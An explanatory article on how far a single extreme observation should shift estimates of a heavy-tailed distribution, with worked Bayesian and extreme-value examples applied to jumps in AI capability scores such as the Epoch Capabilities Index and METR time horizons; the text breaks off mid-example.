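# How much one extreme event should change beliefs about a heavy-tailed process, applied to jumps in AI capability

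## What are heavy tails, and what counts as a jump in AI capability?

Researchers who track AI progress plot each new model's measured ability against its release date and draw a line through the points. For long stretches the points stay close to the line, but occasionally one lands far above it. A capability jump is a gain far beyond what the previous trend predicted for that date. Seismologists, climate scientists and terrorism researchers have faced a similar problem in deciding how much a single record event should change their estimates of what comes next.

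In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one number. The score was a record, and it was higher than the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The next score may fall back to the old trend line, rise from the new level at the old pace, or pull further away from the line. Until later scores settle the matter, anyone planning for the next model has to decide which to expect. That decision depends largely on how often gains this large occur when the pace of progress hasn't changed, which is a question about the tail of the distribution of gains.

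### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, described by the probabilities P(X > x) that a quantity X exceeds some large value x. Tails differ in how quickly these probabilities shrink as x grows. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), they shrink exponentially fast or faster. A draw from a normal distribution lands more than two standard deviations above the mean about once in 44 tries, more than four about once in 32,000, and more than eight about once in 1.6 quadrillion.

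In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially as the values grow, so one event can outweigh many others. *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that usage varies, and some authors reserve the term for distributions with especially heavy tails. The broad definition also includes the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve and the mean and variance are finite.

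Human height has a thin tail. The tallest man on record measured 2.72 meters, roughly one and a half times the average, and adding him to a group of a hundred ordinary men would raise their average height by about a centimeter. City sizes have a heavy tail. Adding Tokyo, with some 37 million people, to a list of a hundred towns of 20,000 raises the average population from 20,000 to nearly 390,000. Earthquake energy also has a heavy tail, since a magnitude 9 earthquake releases about a thousand times the energy of a magnitude 7.

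City populations and earthquake intensities are among the quantities that, according to Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, scientists believe to follow a power law. In a power law

P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−α),

where α is the tail exponent. Doubling the size divides the probability by 2^α. An event twice as large is half as likely if α = 1 and a quarter as likely if α = 2, and the factor stays the same however far out one goes. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Clauset and his co-authors add that real data seldom follow a power law over their whole range. More often the law holds only above some minimum size, which leaves fewer observations from which to estimate α.

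When α is small enough, a power law has an infinite variance, and when α is smaller still, its mean is infinite too. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum value of 1, it has P(X > x) = x^(−α) for every x above 1. The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under the curve of P(X > x), which here is 1 plus the integral of x^(−α) from 1 to infinity. This equals α/(α − 1) when α is greater than 1 and is infinite when α is 1 or less. The variance depends on the mean of X², and the same calculation shows that it is infinite when α is 2 or less. *Anomalous Platelet Transport & Fat-Tailed Distributions* (2020) gives the same thresholds.

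Every observed value is finite, so an infinite mean shows up in practice as a sample average that never settles. The law of large numbers normally guarantees that a sample average approaches the true one, but it fails for such distributions, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out for the textbook case. When α is between 1 and 2, the average does settle, though slowly. The standard deviation is still infinite, so describing a record as "five standard deviations above normal" tells a reader very little.

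Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail exponent α of P(X > x) used above. The million random numbers in Newman's example have a density exponent of 2.5, so their α is 1.5.

### Return periods and the weight of one event

The return period of an event is the average waiting time between events of at least that size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies release ten leading models a year and that one release in fifty beats the trend by ten points or more. Gains of that size then have a return period of five years. The return period for gains of twenty points or more depends on the shape of the tail. If gains above trend follow a power law with α = 2, it is four times as long, or twenty years. If gains follow a bell curve centered on the trend, ten points is about two standard deviations,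 twenty points is about four, and the return period is about 5,000 years. Two forecasters who agree about ten-point gains could therefore differ by a factor of 250 on the return period for twenty-point gains.

A return period is an average, so the events need not be evenly spaced. If releases are independent of one another, the chance of at least one ten-point gain in any given five years is about 64%.

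To turn a surprising result into a change of belief, statisticians use Bayes' rule, which is simplest in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how many times more probable the first of two hypotheses is than the second before we see the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

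Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress has sped up, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A model then scores far above the trend. The forecaster estimates that a score this high had a 30% chance of appearing if progress has sped up and a 5% chance if it has not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 9 and the probability of a speed-up rises to 40%. If the forecaster instead thinks that gains have a heavy tail, so that such a score had a 15% chance even at the old pace, the likelihood ratio drops to 2 and the probability rises to only 18%. The score is then weaker evidence of a speed-up, because a heavy tail makes such scores more likely even without one.

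### Reading a trend line in AI capability

Before anyone can call a result a jump, there has to be a scale on which to measure it. Individual benchmarks, the standardized tests on which developers compare models, serve badly over long periods: once every leading model scores near 100%, the test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, avoids this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method in the spirit of item response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope k. The expected score is

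1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

which comes to 50% when capability equals difficulty. The slope governs how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score on the steeper one, ARC-AGI, climbs from 25% to 72%, and on the shallower one, WeirdML, from 39% to 59%.

Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and publishes each model's score with a 90% interval. The fit doesn't use release dates; the trend line is drawn afterwards by plotting the scores against time. The units are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so the trend's slope in points per year means nothing by itself, but a change in that slope indicates faster or slower progress.

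Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which it introduced with Claude Mythos Preview. That model scored above the company's earlier trend. The AECI uses Epoch AI's method, but most of its benchmarks are internal. Few models have been scored on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two scales are only loosely linked, and AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. To look for acceleration, Anthropic picks a breakpoint in the series, fits a straight line on each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The company also found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure its newest model precisely. The highest score on the chart therefore tends to be the least certain, which makes jumps harder to identify.

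The evaluation group METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on a suite of 170 tasks, most of them in software. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took people about 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster took about eight hours. The researchers then ran models on the same tasks, fitted a curve of each model's success rate against human time, and took the point where the curve crossed 50% as the model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was around 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger task suite, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time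 since 2023 was about 131 days. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

A quantity that keeps doubling forms a straight line only on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps are equal multiples. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. But equal multiples need not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

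The trend is also more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that moves all the points together doesn't change the slope, but it can affect a claim about a jump, which concerns a single point.

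For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours with the five hours of Claude Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. At one doubling every 131 days, the trend predicted about seven and a half hours. Twelve hours looks like a jump, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true value could have been on trend or far above it. The test suite had few long tasks, and METR later marked all its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

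### Outlier, level shift or slope change

Results that follow an unusually high score can form one of three patterns. If the score is a one-off outlier, later results return to the old trend line. The cause may be a measurement that overstates capability, or an unusually expensive model that nobody matches for a while. A level shift is a permanent step up, after which progress continues at the old rate, so the chart shows two parallel lines with a gap between them. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, so the new line moves steadily further from the old one.

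In this example, a trend rises 15 points a year and stands at 150 on the day a model scores 160. In the slope-change row, the new trend line starts at 160 and rises twice as fast, at 30 points a year.

| Shape | Expected score three months later | Expected score one year later |
|---|---|---|
| One-off outlier | 154 | 165 |
| Level shift | 164 | 175 |
| Slope change | 168 | 190 |

After three months, an outlier is already well separated from a level shift or a slope change. Those two differ by only four points, which measurement error could easily hide, so they take longer to tell apart. Scores from before the jump help a little. A slope change alone doesn't raise any model ten points overnight. At double the old pace, a ten-point gap takes eight months to build up, and models released during those months should already have scored increasingly above the old trend.

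Some charts make an outlier harder to recognize because they show only record-setting models. Anthropic's trend line, for instance, ignores models that do not advance the company's frontier. After a ten-point spike, new models that followed the old trend would not appear on such a chart for eight months. A reader would see a flat stretch and might mistake it for a stall, even though progress had continued at its usual rate.

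### What a jump could change

The most immediate belief at stake is the expected trend, meaning where the next models will probably land. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

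A jump can change a forecaster's estimate of the tail, and so of the chance of another jump, without changing the estimated trend. Suppose a forecaster thought a gain of ten points above trend would happen once in a century, and one arrives in the second year of watching. Even if later models return to the old trend line and the forecaster keeps using it for the typical release, a return period of a hundred years is now hard to defend.

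Takeoff models, which describe how fast AI capability grows once AI contributes to AI research, also differ widely. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. In other takeoff models, constraints such as a shortage of computing power limit the gains. How much a jump helps in choosing between these models depends mainly on its cause. Even a much steeper trend is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development if the change came from human ideas or larger budgets.

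For this reason, forecasters look for evidence on causes as well as scores. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were forecasting when AI would be so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After the update, all of them expected it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

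## How much can one extreme observation say about a tail?

In the earlier example, the same high score was much weaker evidence of a speed-up for a forecaster who assumed a heavier tail. Estimating a tail from data is hard because most records contain only a handful of large events. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, makes this easier by showing that the tails of very different quantities tend toward a few possible shapes.

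### Two limit theorems

The first theorem concerns block maxima. Divide a long record into blocks of equal length, such as years, and keep only the largest value in each. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution. If the maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into any stable pattern as the blocks get longer, that pattern is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

P(maximum ≤ z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

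wherever the square bracket is positive. The location μ says roughly where the maxima lie, the scale σ says how widely they spread, and the shape parameter ξ governs the tail. Covino (2025), in *Extreme value distribution for GRB prompt data*, compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many kinds of data come to follow a normal distribution.

The second theorem uses every observation above a high threshold u. For most common distributions, the amounts by which these observations exceed u come to follow the generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

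P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ_u]^(−1/ξ).

The ξ here is the same as in the GEV distribution. *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (Yue, Martinez Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) sets out its three cases. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a largest possible value, u − σ_u/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−(x − u)/σ_u), a thin tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite once ξ reaches 1/2 and the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1.

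The choice of ξ matters little just above the threshold and enormously far beyond it. With σ_u = 1, the chances that an observation already above the threshold exceeds it by more than 5 or 10 units are:

| ξ | By more than 5 | By more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | impossible |
| 0 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 243 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 36 |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 11 |

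For a Pareto distribution with minimum value 1, both theorems take a line or two to check. All n observations fall below x with probability (1 − x^(−α))^n, which for large x is close to exp(−n·x^(−α)). This is a GEV distribution with ξ = 1/α, so the maximum has the same tail exponent as the data, as Taleb (2020) shows in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. An observation that exceeds a threshold u also exceeds a higher value x with probability (x/u)^(−α), so the excess over u follows a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/α and σ_u = u/α.

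Other distributions approach their limits more slowly. Maxima of normal data approach the ξ = 0 case so slowly that Taleb recommends using the exact distribution of the maximum instead. Longer blocks and higher thresholds improve the approximation but leave fewer data points to fit. The theorems therefore give the formula, but we still have to estimate ξ from a small number of extreme observations.

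### How the odds grow with surprise

Suppose an analyst is choosing between two fully specified models for a quantity centered on zero. One is the standard normal distribution, and the other is a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has power-law tails with α = 3. The likelihood ratio for a single observation is the height of the t curve at that value divided by that of the normal curve.

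| Observed value | Normal density | Student t density | Ratio, t to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 0.0675 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.00443 | 0.0230 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.000134 | 0.00916 | 68 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.00422 | 2,800 |

A value of 2 provides almost no evidence for choosing between the normal and t distributions, but a value of 5 favors the t distribution by about 2,800 to 1. The normal density shrinks like e^(−x²/2) and the t density only like x^(−4), so the logarithm of the ratio of the t density to the normal density grows roughly as x²/2 − 4 ln x. An analyst who initially gave the t distribution a 1% probability would still give it about 1% after seeing a 2, but 97% after seeing a 5.

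Ordinary values are also evidence, but each one is weak. If the data are normal, an average observation favors the normal model by a factor of about 1.07, so it would take roughly 115 of them to offset the evidence from a single value of 5.

The ratio should use the exact value observed. Comparing the chances of a value of *at least* 5 instead gives a ratio of about 27,000, which overstates the evidence nearly tenfold.

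### Estimating a tail exponent from a few events

In practice nobody hands the analyst two finished models, and α itself has to be estimated. For a Pareto tail above a minimum x_min, the value of α that makes the data most probable is

α = n / Σ ln(x/x_min),

where n is the number of events above the minimum and the sum runs over all of them. The standard error is about α/√n. (*Power-law distributions in empirical data* derives the equivalent results for the density exponent.) Taleb adds that the estimate runs slightly high in small samples, by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average, so tails tend to look a little thinner than they are.

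Suppose an analyst has 20 events whose logarithms sum to 10. The estimate is α = 20/10 = 2, with a standard error of about 0.45. Under that estimate, the chance that the next event is more than 100 times the minimum is 100^(−2), or 1 in 10,000.

Then an event exactly 100 times the minimum occurs. It adds ln 100, about 4.6, to the sum, so the new estimate of α is 21/14.6, or about 1.44. The estimated chance of an event more than 100 times the minimum is now 100^(−1.44), about 1 in 750, which is roughly 13 times what it was. The estimate of α has moved by little more than one standard error, but even a modest change in α greatly changes the probability far out in the tail.

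A longer record dampens the effect. With 200 earlier events and a log sum of 100, the starting estimate is again 2. The same extreme event lowers it only to 1.92, and the estimated chance of another rises by a factor of about 1.4. (Both calculations assume that the analyst would have studied the record whether or not the extreme event had happened.)

One huge value moves the estimate less than it moves a plain average, because the event enters through its logarithm. If the first 20 events averaged twice the minimum, which is the mean of a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the new event would raise the sample average to 6.7 times the minimum. The mean implied by the new exponent, α/(α − 1), is only 3.3 times the minimum. *Robust and efficient estimation for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GEV fits with positive ξ, where a very large value has a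 relatively mild effect and a value close to the distribution's lower bound can have a far greater one.

In October 2022, satellites recorded GRB 221009A, a gamma-ray burst more than ten times brighter than any seen before. Covino took the largest burst in each 30-day block of the Fermi satellite's catalogue, which gave 207 maxima over 17 years, and fitted a generalized extreme value distribution with and without the record. Without it, the chance of a burst delivering that much energy was negligible even over thousands of years. Including it gave a median return period of about 1,000 years, with a 95% range that reached down to about 150. One observation in 207 changed the estimate from practically impossible to very rare, although the record still lay far outside the fitted distribution.

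### What a prior changes

The 13-fold rise in the Pareto example comes from treating each estimate of α as exact. With only 20 events, many other values of α were plausible from the start. A Bayesian analyst accounts for this by giving α a probability distribution instead of a single value.

A gamma distribution is a convenient prior for α. It has two parameters, a shape a and a rate b, and its mean is a/b. When a Pareto event arrives, the updated distribution for α is also a gamma, with a raised by 1 and b raised by the event's log size. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) uses this rule to update an expert's opinion about large financial losses, one observation at a time. The prior's a and b can therefore be read as a number of past events and the sum of their log sizes. *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values* (Bousquet and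 Keller, 2017) similarly builds priors for extreme value models that carry the same information as a "virtual sample" of earlier observations.

In the example, the first 20 events become a prior with a = 20 and b = 10, whose mean is 2. Averaging over all values of α gives the predictive chance that the next event exceeds x times the minimum:

P(X > x) = [b/(b + ln x)]^a.

For x = 100, this is (10/14.6)^20, or about 0.05%. After the extreme event, a is 21 and b is 14.6, so the chance rises to (14.6/19.2)^21, or about 0.32%. The rise is six-fold instead of 13-fold, mostly because the Bayesian analyst started with a chance five times the 0.01% that α = 2 gives. That starting chance is higher because it is an average over possible values of α, and low values raise the chance of an extreme event far more than equally plausible high values reduce it.

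This averaging also makes the predicted mean infinite. *Quasi-conjugate Bayes estimates for GPD parameters and application to heavy tails modelling* (2011) shows that if data are exponential and the rate has a gamma distribution with shape a, the predictions follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/a. The logarithm of a Pareto quantity is exponential, so in the example the log sizes acquire a slightly heavy tail, with ξ = 0.05, from uncertainty alone. The sizes themselves then have a tail heavier than any power law, and so an infinite mean. According to *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009), the infinite mean comes from the small probability that α is 1 or less, and an analyst who doesn't want it must restrict the prior to values above 1. In the example, the extreme event raised that probability from about 0.35% to about 7%, a change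 that an analyst with the restricted prior would have missed.

Analysts who work with the GEV or generalized Pareto distribution face the same choice about ξ. One common approach is a "penalized complexity" prior, which treats the exponential tail, ξ = 0, as the default and gives heavier tails progressively less weight. *INLA goes extreme* (2018) uses it to favor light and moderately heavy tails over unrealistically heavy ones. *Practical strategies for GEV-based regression models for extremes* (2021) restricts the prior to 0 ≤ ξ < 1, so no data can lead to a model with an infinite mean. Such choices are based partly on experience. *Reparameterization of extreme value framework for improved Bayesian workflow* (2022) reports that the great majority of datasets have a ξ between −1/2 and 1/2, but warns that a strong preference for zero can distort the estimate when the true value is not zero.

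Suppose ξ is either 0 or 0.2, with σ_u = 1 in both cases. An excess of 10 is about 30 times more probable under ξ = 0.2. If an analyst gave ξ = 0.2 a prior probability of 10%, observing that excess raises it to 77% and makes the predicted chance of another excess above 10 seven times higher. If the prior was one in a thousand, the probability rises to only 3% and the predicted chance roughly triples. An analyst who had fixed ξ at zero learns nothing about the tail from the same event. Two statisticians with a record of a few dozen extremes can therefore make predictions about the next one that differ severalfold without either making a mistake, so each should state the prior along with the result.

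### Taleb's asymmetry

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, argues that one sufficiently extreme event can rule out a thin tail, but a record without extreme events cannot show that the tail is thin, because a heavy-tailed process may go a long time without producing one. The t distribution in the comparison above yields a value over 5 about once in 130 draws, so 46% of records with 100 draws contain no such value.

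Taleb's main example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the average. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2011) calculates that, under a normal distribution, even a daily loss of six standard deviations should occur only about once in four million years of trading. For ten, Taleb puts the chance at about 1 in 10^23 under a normal distribution and 1 in 203 under a Student t with α = 2. Someone who had given the t distribution a prior probability of one in a million would be almost certain of it after such a loss. The loss showed that the partners' model was wrong, but they described it as bad luck. Taleb's rule of thumb is to reject the normal distribution after any event beyond four or five standard deviations.

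Estimates of α are lopsided in the same way. When Argentina's stock market crashed on August 12, 2019, that single day's data sharply lowered Taleb's estimate of its α. He notes that raising the estimate again would take a very long time. In the Pareto example, the extreme event also lowers the estimate quickly, from 2 to 1.44, and it takes 135 further events with the old average log size to bring it back up to 1.9.

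Still, a record without extreme values is stronger evidence than the slogan implies. A hundred draws from a normal distribution typically favor it over the t distribution by about 1,000 to 1, because the t distribution would also have produced more values around 3 and 4. Such a record is strong evidence against a process that often produces large values, but weak evidence against one that behaves normally 999 times in 1,000 and produces an extreme value the other time. The lower end of Taleb's rule is also too strict for long records. A value of 4 favors the t distribution by 68 to 1, and about 60 ordinary observations are enough to cancel that.

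*Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) argues that we can learn nothing from data about the tail beyond the largest value observed, so we can't prove that a tail is heavy any more than we can prove that it is thin. It tests the Hill estimator, which applies the formula for α to only the largest observations in a sample. The formula returns a number whether or not the data follow a power law. On 10,000 draws from a distribution whose tail falls off exponentially, the estimator gave values that would normally indicate a very heavy tail.

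### When an extreme value misleads

Rejecting the thin tail is safe only if the extreme value is real, the analyst has the right scale, and one process produced all the data.

Measurement error is the most ordinary reason for doubt. The earlier value of 5 favored the t distribution by 2,800 to 1. If one reading in a hundred is a gross error, equally likely to land anywhere between −10 and 10, that ratio falls to about 9 to 1, because an error could plausibly produce a 5 even if the true quantity is normal. Such errors are common. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields, and found that disagreements of five standard deviations occurred up to 100,000 times more often than the stated uncertainties implied. The errors had heavy tails, so an outlier may be better evidence about the instrument than about the quantity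 it measures.

Small measurement errors also matter. Yue and colleagues studied earthquakes at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, where recorded magnitudes are uncertain by about 0.1 to 0.3. Small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones, so errors lift more earthquakes over a threshold than they push below it. An analyst who ignores this gets a biased estimate of the tail and too narrow a margin of error. Record-breaking events are especially hard to measure because they can overwhelm the equipment. The gamma-ray burst GRB 221009A saturated the Fermi detector, and Covino used a corrected peak brightness ten times the catalogue value.

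An ordinary value can look like an outlier if the assumed scale is wrong. The 2,800 to 1 ratio assumes that the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1. If the true figure is 1.5, the ratio drops to 4 to 1, and if it is 2, the same observation favors the normal distribution by 2 to 1. An analyst who estimates the standard deviation from a short, calm stretch of data can easily be that far off. The choice of what to measure also matters. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo found that deaths in pandemics follow a power law with α below 1, and Taleb shows that the corresponding growth rates have a thin, exponential tail, so the same pandemic can be an extreme outlier in deaths but fairly ordinary in its growth rate.

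The hardest case to exclude is a mixture of regimes. *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* (2018) simulates a process that usually draws a number evenly from between −0.1 and 0.1, but about one time in 19 draws from between −1 and 1. Out of 500 points, at least six lay more than five standard deviations from the center. By Taleb's rule this would be a clear sign of a heavy tail, but the process can't produce a value more than 1 from the center, or about seven standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality, a classical bound on how far data can stray from their mean, allows even a quantity with a fixed maximum to land 20 standard deviations away as often as once in 400 draws. An extreme event can therefore discredit a particular thin-tailed model, such as the normal distribution with a known scale, without discrediting thin tails in general.

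Taleb has little patience for this defense and cites the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's complaint that anyone can add jumps to a normal model after the fact to fit whatever happened. The complaint is fair when the outlier is the only evidence for a second regime. But sometimes there is other evidence, as in Taleb's own data. He calculated the kurtosis of US stock returns, a measure of how much extreme values dominate, over longer and longer periods. It didn't settle toward the value for a normal distribution when the days were in their true order, but it did once he shuffled them. He attributes the difference to volatile days arriving in clusters. Astronomers have proposed that GRB 221009A belonged to a separate population of bursts with unusually narrow beams, which would make such events as frequent as one in 200 years.

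A mixture and a power law can give similar probabilities for another event about as large as the last one, since both must allow for what has already happened. They differ on much larger events. The simulated mixture cannot produce a value above 1, whereas a power law has no upper limit.

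## When does an outlier change the trend, and when only the tail?

When a score is far above the trend, a forecaster can attribute it to measurement error and keep the old trend line, accept it and raise the line, or settle somewhere in between. Under Bayes' rule, the right choice depends mostly on whether the forecaster's prior or the measurement error has the heavier tail.

### When a measurement contradicts the prior

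Suppose a forecaster's prior for a new model's true capability, in points above the trend, is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model then scores 10. If the measurement error is also normal with standard deviation 1, the posterior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the forecaster is almost certain that the true value lies between 3 and 7. Yet 5 is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the score. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, call such a compromise unrealistic because it contradicts both sources of information.

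Now suppose the measurement error follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The posterior density at a capability θ is proportional to

e^(−θ²/2) × [1 + (10 − θ)²/3]^(−2).

The first factor comes from the prior and the second from the error. Moving from θ = 5 to θ = 0 multiplies the first by about 270,000 and divides the second by only about 14. The posterior mean is therefore close to the prior, at about 0.4. Repeating the calculation for other scores gives these estimates:

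| Score | Estimate with normal error | Estimate with Student t error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With Student t error, the estimate rises until the score reaches about 3 and then falls, because a large error becomes the likelier explanation.

Swapping the two distributions reverses the result. If the prior is the Student t and the error is normal, a score of 10 gives an estimate of 9.6. With either arrangement, the posterior ends up near the source with the thinner tail. The blog post *Bayesian surprise* (2017) shows the same reversal with a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student t with 1 degree of freedom. When both tails are heavy, the posterior has two peaks, which are at about 0.3 and 9.7 if the prior and the error are both Student t. The mean is still 5, but values near 5 are about seven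 times less probable than values near either peak. A forecaster who reported only the mean would therefore be reporting one of the less likely values.

Statisticians call this behavior outlier rejection. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who described it in 1961. Philip Dawid formalized it in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan developed the theory further in 1979. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) calls a model fully robust if, as an outlier moves infinitely far from the other data, the posterior approaches what it would have been without the outlier. The values in the last column of the table are moving toward this limit.

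O'Hagan and Pericchi note that the theory's proofs cover much simpler models than the ones statisticians routinely use. Pia and Vanhatalo found that some models of counts, such as the number of animals seen at a site, can reject an absurdly high count but not an absurdly high value of the variable meant to explain it. As that value grows without limit, the variable's estimated effect and the uncertainty around it both shrink to zero. In their data on polar bears in the Kara Sea, a single faulty value from a satellite image had a large effect on the results. Straight-line trends don't have this asymmetry, since an error in either variable produces a point far from the line.

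Enough repeated measurements can also overcome the rejection of an outlier. In the example with a normal prior and Student t error, six independent measurements of exactly 10 would still leave the most probable capability at only about 3.4. With eight, it would be about 8.8. A thin-tailed prior is thus a strong assumption, and someone who chose the normal distribution for convenience may not have meant to dismiss six consistent measurements.

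### Errors in measurement and steps in progress

In a series of AI models, the prior for the next model's capability comes from the sizes of earlier gains, so its tail is the tail of the distribution of gains. A high score could therefore come from a heavy tail in either of two places, and the forecast depends on which.

If measurement errors have a heavy tail and steps do not, the forecaster should mostly ignore the score, because the jump will probably disappear at the next measurement. If steps have a heavy tail and measurement errors are small, the forecaster should treat nearly all of the jump as real and expect later models to build on it.

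A forecaster can accept the new level without expecting much faster progress. Suppose the forecaster estimates that a typical release gains 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 on that estimate, and that individual gains scatter around the typical one with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A release then gains 12 points, 10 more than expected, and repeated tests confirm it. The earlier calculation applies again, this time to the typical gain, and the estimate rises from 2 points to only 2.4. If the forecaster had assumed that gains scatter normally, with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate would have risen to 7. With heavy-tailed steps, the forecaster moves the whole trend line up by 10 points but barely changes its slope.

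A heavier tail can raise the long-run average rate, because the average includes the rare large steps. Suppose gains follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of one point. If the forecaster lowers the estimate of the tail exponent α from 3 to 1.5, the median forecast for the next release rises only from 1.26 points to 1.59, but the mean doubles from 1.5 to 3, so the expected total over 100 releases goes from 150 points to 300. Most runs of 100 releases would fall short of 300, since a few runs with enormous gains pull the average up. For the same reason, a line fitted to a calm stretch of data tends to understate the long-run rate.

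This effect depends on large steps going mainly upward. Measurement errors that are equally likely in either direction cancel out in the long run, even if their tails are heavy, as long as their mean is finite.

### What the next measurement shows

At the moment of the jump, the data cannot show which explanation is right. Chen and Liu (1993) prove this in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* for four kinds of disturbance, including a one-off outlier and a level shift. When the unusual value is the last in the series, all four give exactly the same estimate of its size, so only later values can distinguish them.

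Harrison and Stevens (1971) built a forecasting method around this problem. It explicitly models temporary disturbances, changes in level and changes in slope, and updates the probability of each with every new data point. Smith and West (1983) extended a related method to clinical monitoring, where it continually updates the probability that a patient's readings have changed and the probability of each kind of change.

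For example, suppose measurement noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, and one release scores 6 points above the trend. A second model arrives half a year later. If the first score was a one-off outlier, the second should land on the old trend line. If the level shifted, the second should also land 6 points above that line. If the slope changed half a year before the first release, the second should land 12 points above it, because the new slope adds an extra 6 points every half year.

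The new model scores 7 points above the old trend line. With a standard deviation of 2, the likelihood of missing a forecast by m points is proportional to e^(−m²/8).

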